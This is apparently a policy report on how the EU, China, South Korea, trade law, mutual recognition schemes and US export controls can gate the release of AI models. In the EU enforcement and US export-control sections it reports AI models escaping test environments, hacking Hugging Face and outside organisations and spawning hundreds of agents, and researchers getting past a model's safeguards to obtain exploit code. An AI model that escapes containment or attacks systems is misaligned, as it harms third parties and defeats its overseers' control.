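The European Commission's less familiar power to order interim measures comes closest to a veto. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence that a developer has infringed the Act. It can do this before it opens formal proceedings.

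A licensing system would keep a model off the market until the regulator had finished its work, but in the EU the launch goes ahead unless the Commission notices a danger, finds evidence of an infringement and acts in time. The AI Office had around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The headline of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* suggests that only about 40 of 140 work on safety.

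### The first test of the new powers

The first serious test came from models that had left their test environments, not from a product launch. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during testing. Two models had produced more than 700 agents that joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

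The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other, about safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. The AI Office also asked about testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

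Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to the summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them formal requests.

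On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. The companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, Virkkunen added that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for any permission system that relies on the developer's own account.

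In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies to its requests. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

The companies' best defence is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also warned that the current rules do not apply during testing and leave Europeans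 unprotected.

The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing as such, though it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

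Each side has a reasonable argument. The duty to assess risk would mean little if it began only on the day of launch, when the dangerous experiments might already be over. But the exclusion expressly covers models as well as finished systems. The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission little help, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have reached no consensus. In a document on IPEX, a website for EU parliamentary documents, the Commission had already promised guidance on the research exemptions because companies found them unclear.

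Whether the Act covers a model in testing also affects the Commission's power to stop its launch. The Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement to keep a model off the market. If the Act does not cover a model in testing, the Commission may struggle to show an infringement before the release. It would then have to wait until the model went on sale, even if tests had already gone badly.

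Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that if the Commission restricts a model, the developer can say it has shut that model down and now uses a different one.

### China and South Korea

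China comes closer to requiring a decision before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this broadly to public chatbots. The company submits the material through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits for acceptance. The procedure is officially called "filing", but in practice it works like a licence.

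A technical document from February 2024 explained what an assessment should contain. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Its model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. Many of the risks concerned political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model that is good at hacking hospital computer systems could do well on such a test if it handled politics as the regulator wished.

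By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. The Measures also apply to foreign companies that serve the Chinese public, and the regulator can have network operators block their services if they do not comply. Companies that use a model internally, or offer it only abroad, do not have to file. The filing lets China control what its own public can use, but it does not protect people in other countries who use, or are harmed by, a Chinese model.

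South Korea chose a lighter approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Companies must determine whether their system is "high-impact", a category that includes uses in health care, hiring and lending. They can ask the science ministry to confirm their assessment. They must also manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. The law encourages them to seek certification before selling a system but does not require it.

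Foreign companies that pass one of several thresholds, such as a million Korean users a day, must appoint a representative in Korea. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop a violation, which would matter far more to a frontier developer than the maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

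### Trade law

Membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) limits the conditions a receiving state can set. For goods, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids rules that treat foreign products worse than similar domestic ones or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety. The same limits apply to conformity assessments, which check whether products meet the rules. Country B could require an independent check of every AI medical device, but it would have trouble defending a check only for imported devices, or a year-long procedure when a month-long one would give the same assurance.

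A model that customers reach over the internet is more likely to count as a service. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country's obligations depend largely on which sectors it has agreed to open. Many countries made their commitments in the 1990s, and lawyers can argue over whether those commitments cover a chatbot.

A dispute over online gambling shows how the rules might work. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from taking bets over the internet. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its gambling market and that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban evenly, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

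A country that wants to refuse foreign AI models should therefore apply the same test to its own. The EU's AI Act is fairly safe from a charge of open discrimination because its duties also fall on European developers. A government could also invoke the exceptions for public safety or essential security. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a final ruling by appealing. Political retaliation may be the larger worry. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using technology laws to target American companies.

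### Companies that stay away and users who get round the block

A company can also respond to a demanding approval process by not applying. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. It published the weights elsewhere under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use those models directly. European developers lost lawful access, though the licence could not stop anyone from obtaining a copy.

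The threat to refuse a product is strongest when the market is large and its people can manage without the product. The EU has around 450 million inhabitants, so developers give up a lot of revenue if they leave. A small country with the same law might wait longer for new models or never receive them. If the model finds software flaws, the wait would also leave B's hospitals exposed to attack.

People can also get around geographic blocks. In the spring of 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of software developers in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Still, the order led OpenAI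 to add privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and Italy let the service return.

Those changes protected ordinary users, who mostly accept whatever version of a product a company offers them. A block gives B much less protection against an attacker, since someone willing to hack into a hospital will also be willing to disguise their location.

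## When one country accepts another's approval

A small country could accept another government's decision instead of running its own approval procedure, and its hospitals might then get the model without a long wait. If 50 countries each insisted on their own tests, the developer would have to file 50 applications, and the countries would compete for the few people who know how to test such a model. But if 49 of them relied on the other one's tests, any flaw that country missed would reach all 50.

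One country can rely on another's tests and approvals to different degrees. If country B accepts only test results from country A, a laboratory report from A counts as evidence, but B still applies its own rules and makes its own decision. B can also let a laboratory in A certify products against B's rules, as the United States and the EU agreed to do in 1998 for telecommunications equipment, among other goods. B relies on A most when it treats A's final approval as its own, as EU countries do with certificates from each other's notified bodies. Mutual recognition is an agreement under which countries accept each other's tests or approvals in any of these ways.

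### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on each other's approvals for decades. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft examines the design and issues a type certificate. The country that registers an individual aircraft then gives it a certificate of airworthiness. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, other countries must recognise the certificate of airworthiness if the standards behind it meet an international minimum. An Ethiopian airliner can therefore land in London without a British inspection of its design.

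Countries use bilateral agreements to settle whether they accept each other's type certificates for aircraft. Britain, for example, does not have to accept a foreign certificate for aircraft on its own register. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, one authority "validates" the other's certificate and concentrates on features that are new or especially important for safety.

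The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate the same month. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities later found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Foreign authorities that accepted the FAA's judgment were therefore relying largely on Boeing.

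Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The day after the second crash, the FAA told other regulators that the MAX was still airworthy, but China and Indonesia grounded it that day. The FAA grounded it two days later, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two flights.

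| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Let it fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | Late December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | 6 September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

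Before the crashes, an FAA certificate was enough to get the MAX into service almost everywhere within months. Afterwards, EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS and flew its own tests. EASA and Canada also let pilots disconnect a warning device that could distract them during a sensor failure, which the FAA had not done. Brazil, which had worked on the review with the American, Canadian and European authorities, cleared the aircraft a week after the FAA. China took more than a year longer, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Trade tensions with the United States may explain part of that delay.

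Aviation authorities still accept each other's approvals, but they now check more carefully before doing so. EASA has examined the flight controls of Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X, more closely than it once would have.

### Type approval for cars that drive themselves

Many countries have a similar arrangement for vehicles, and it already covers AI. To grant type approval, an authority examines a sample of a vehicle or part and certifies the whole type. The maker must then keep production consistent with the sample. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same technical regulation accept each other's type approvals. According to the European Commission, manufacturers benefit from knowing that other parties to the agreement will treat their products as compliant with national law.

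The agreement has always included some protection against a careless examiner. Its original text (available from the Armenian legal database ARLIS) required authorities to send each other a form for every type they approved or rejected, so a maker turned down in one country would find it harder to apply quietly in another. If equipment might threaten road safety, a country could also prohibit its sale and use on its own territory.

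In June 2026 the parties voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, which do all of the driving themselves. It is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, the parties adopt it automatically unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections. A country that objects is not bound, even if the regulation passes.

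*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, from CTV News, reports that officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. They voted for identical rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. A robotaxi could therefore meet the same standard in Germany and China but still need a separate decision from China.

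UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that its maker must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. In reports of the negotiating sessions, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

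That makes the first examiner's judgment more important. Two competent authorities will usually measure the same braking distance, but they may disagree about whether a long safety argument is convincing. In the same sessions, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would apply to a country that only receives an approval. The British delegate answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A receiving country may therefore have to accept a safety argument without having anyone qualified to check it.

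### Tesla's Dutch approval

The new UN regulation does not cover driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), where a human remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, with hands off the wheel but ready to take over.

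Other EU countries did not have to accept the Dutch approval, because the system did not fully comply with existing EU rules. The Netherlands used an exemption for new technology, which requires proof that the technology is at least as safe as the rules demand. Under *Chapter VII New technologies or new concepts* of the EU's vehicle regulation, such an approval is valid only in the country that grants it until the Commission authorises it for the whole EU. The approving authority must immediately send a file to the Commission and the other member states, and any of those states may accept the approval before the Commission decides.

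Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). It was published by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety and had urged governments to be cautious. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* reports that Slovenia accepted the Dutch approval in September without testing the system itself.

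Finland looked more closely, although only about 6,500 cars there could use the system. Its transport agency, Traficom (2026), reviewed the Dutch documents with RDW and Tesla. It asked how a driver would regain control on a slippery road when the wheel was already turning, and how the car would overtake on two-lane roads with bends and hills. It also questioned a setting that let the car travel up to 50 percent above the detected speed limit. Finland eventually accepted the approval. By the time Italy did the same in November, 12 EU countries allowed the system, according to UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system*.

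Those 12 countries have less than a third of the EU's population. EU-wide authorisation needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population, so the large countries had a lot of leverage. After objections from Germany, France and others, Tesla cut the speed setting to 10 percent above the limit, tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. On 4 December France's transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The vote is due on 15 December. If it fails, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and countries will have to withdraw every approval based on it, as the Danish road authority explained in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

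Independent researchers said the safety statistics Tesla gave RDW were misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW answered in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and collected its own. If so, the disputed figures may have mattered little to the Dutch decision, but a government that simply copied that decision would have had no way to tell whether they did.

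In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that the committee effectively makes policy for all assisted driving, yet meets behind closed doors and gives the public no formal way to be heard. Traficom's account supports the claim about policy, since it shows how one national approval can end up changing the standard for everyone. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then adapt the general rules, which will take around two years, and every manufacturer will be able to use the technology.

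### Medical software

Medical device regulators share less of the decision. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer can serve all five countries. The auditors examine how the company designs products, controls changes and handles complaints, but they do not decide whether a particular device works. A company that passes the audit and makes software for finding strokes on brain scans still needs each country's permission to sell it.

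AI software creates a further difficulty because its makers want to keep improving it. Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes in advance. Suppose the company wants to retrain its stroke software on images from a new brand of scanner. In its application, the company describes the change, the data and tests it will use, the accuracy the new version must reach, and the risks. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. It would have to apply again to make the software find tumours as well, because that was not in the plan.

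Japan has had a comparable procedure since 2020, and in 2023 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for such plans. But the FDA's approval of a plan has no legal effect in Canada. A hospital in Boston could receive the improved software while one in Toronto waits for the Canadian regulator to approve it.

### What is missing for general-purpose models

Recognition works best when both countries apply the same standard. Tesla's approval ran into trouble partly because its system departed from the shared rules, which left each government to decide what counted as equally safe. General-purpose models have hardly any common standard. The American threshold for hacking ability is classified, China's filing tests focus on what a chatbot will say, and the EU's code lets developers set their own limits for acceptable risk. Test results also vary with the tools a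 model may use and the number of attempts it gets, so country B would need the details of a test to rely on the score.

B must also be able to trust whoever examined the system first. With the 737 MAX, the examiner had left too much of the examination to the manufacturer. Frontier models often have no official decision for B to recognise, so B could at most use test results, such as the British institute's, as evidence.

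A second country can use the examiner's file to find problems that matter locally, as Finland did with its winding roads. No general rule gives that country the file on a frontier model. The EU's AI Office receives reports from developers, but countries outside the EU have no right to them, and developers will resist sending details of dangerous capabilities to dozens of governments.

Country B has the power to suspend a model under its own law, and it should keep that power in any recognition agreement. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day after the second crash, before investigators had established the cause. A rule that made country B wait for country A to admit a mistake would have kept the MAX flying longer.

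Planned changes would be harder to approve for a general-purpose model than for stroke software. The medical company can name the one task it wants to improve and test the software on it, but a developer that retrains a general model may also improve abilities it did not intend to change, including hacking. B would have to limit its recognition to a particular version, or require new tests whenever a change could affect a dangerous capability.

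Country C gains little from this. In aviation, C can at least close its airspace to an aircraft it distrusts, whoever certified it. But if B recognises A's approval of the hacking model, C has no comparable way to keep out attacks by B's users.

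## Permission from the country where the system was built

Country A can stop the company from selling its hacking model to country B, even if B has tested the model and wants it. It does this through export controls, which make it illegal to supply certain goods, software or technology to foreigners without a government licence. A can enforce a refusal more easily than any other country because the company, its managers and most of its money are there.

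The United States uses this power over AI more than any other country does, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and many of the leading models. China has this power too, and in August 2020 it added content-recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. That gave the Chinese government a say in whether TikTok's Chinese owner could sell the app's American business.

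### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, "export" covers much more than shipping a product abroad.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items. Each entry gives technical limits and the reasons for control, which determine the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. An exporter can compare its chip with the list to see whether it has to apply. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review applications.

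The company may also need a licence before an Indian engineer can work on the chip's design in its California office. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The rule does not cover lawful permanent residents of the United States.

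American law still applies once the chips are abroad. If a dealer in Singapore wants to sell them to a customer in China, the sale is a re-export, and the dealer may need an American licence even though neither party is American. A sale to another user within Singapore is an "in-country transfer" and can also require a licence.

These chips came from a factory in Taiwan and may never have been in the United States. American law can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some of these. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop Taiwanese factories from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

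BIS can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a general rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter is much quicker than a new entry on the list. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that issuing one does not require formal agreement from the other three departments.

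### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups and, for the first time, put the weights of AI models on the control list.

| Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
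| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits for companies based there | No licence for companies based there |
| Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland | Small orders free; larger ones within a national quota of roughly 50,000 leading chips for 2025 to 2027, with separate allowances for approved data centre operators | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
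| China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse |

The US government alone decided which group each country belonged to. It put ten EU members in the first group and seventeen in the middle one, although they share a single market. A government in the middle group could double its quota by agreeing to American terms on technology security, so the rule also gave the United States bargaining power.

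The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model. It covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips under American control. A bank in Warsaw could have used an American model over the internet, because the rule did not restrict remote use, but the developer would have needed a licence to put the model's weights on a server in Poland.

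Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The regulations remained in place, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded them in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). By abandoning the rule, the administration gave up the only list entry written for model weights, a year before it wanted to control a model.

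### Licences that follow a chip into a data centre

Chip controls remained after the Diffusion Rule ended. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operated. But a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

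Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for Norwegian customers, and two years later wants to rent half of them to a company whose parent is in Shenzhen. Under the new rule, the operator needs permission from BIS even though the chips will stay in Norway, because the change of customer makes this a restricted use of the data centre.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. It equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres or renting through an intermediary. BIS decides applications case by case.

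The exporter has to tell the data centre about this condition at the time of sale, unless the sale already has a licence. It must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before it ships anything. American officials can therefore influence how the data centre runs its business without sending inspectors to Norway, because the supplier does much of the checking and an operator that ignores the rule may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

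Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company in Malaysia may therefore get chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs.

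A home state could in principle use the same method for safety, for instance by licensing chips only to data centre operators that refuse to run untested models. Under the November rule, the need for a licence depends mostly on who owns the customer. A Chinese-owned company that wants to study crop diseases may need a licence to rent enough chips, while a British company training a model to find software flaws does not. Dechert mentions one exclusion based on use, for commercial recommendation systems that do not generate content.

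### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary testing scheme for frontier models. The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section on that scheme. A later provision in the text the White House published preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include export control.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April, but the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts its release in June. The model Anthropic announced in April was the earlier Mythos Preview.

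At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It now needed a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

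Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

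If that is right, foreigners lost access to an ability they could easily get elsewhere. A government might still worry that people who had got past the safeguards within days would soon do it again, with worse results. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a much broader method eventually. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the urgency of the June order harder to understand.

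Anthropic also complained about the procedure. In its statement on the day of the order, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Officials, however, said that Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

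### How the models came back

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, in a second letter. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Access for everyone else still required permission, and Fable 5 remained switched off. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The organisations that regained access were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its foreign Glasswing partners when the controls ended.

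Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

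Anthropic thus got its licence requirement removed by negotiating. There was no public standard for how good the new filter had to be, and the company promised much more than a fix for the flaw Amazon had found.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

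The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported.

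On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch. OpenAI had received no order and faced no stated penalty, so it could legally have released the model in June. But it made its decision two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's best models. Fear of the same treatment may not be the whole explanation, because Axios's source said OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before the Anthropic order.

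### Is using a model an export?

Sending model weights to a foreign company is probably an export of technology, at least if the weights are unpublished. The June order went further and covered people who typed a question and received an answer without ever seeing the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this extension unprecedented.

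The Harvard Law Review essay gives reasons to doubt that it was lawful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Similarly, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might work out some of the source code from it.

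Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, it makes some sense to treat access as a transfer of the technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs the information to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item.

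The section of the regulations that Lutnick cited also fits the order badly. It concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what military intelligence use he had in mind. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the law requires for controls on emerging technology, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

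The November chip rule is easier to defend because it controls a physical chip. BIS can say that it is restricting what people do with something American companies exported, whereas with Fable 5 only answers crossed the border.

Legion LegalTech sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order and saying it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion is based in San Jose, although some accounts make this sound like a lawsuit by Canadian users. It employs Canadians who work from Canada, and it said that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival, according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It argued that giving someone cloud access to a model does not release the technology, and that the model's output may be "informational material",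 which another law protects from some trade restrictions.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may leave a judge little to decide. The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A hospital in country C would have a weaker case than Legion, because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

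### A framework that nobody outside may read

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. The White House said in early August that they had met the deadline, but it would not publish the scheme. An official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

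Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended a briefing on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account of that briefing, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also reports that several offices take part in a review of up to 30 days, during which the developer must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

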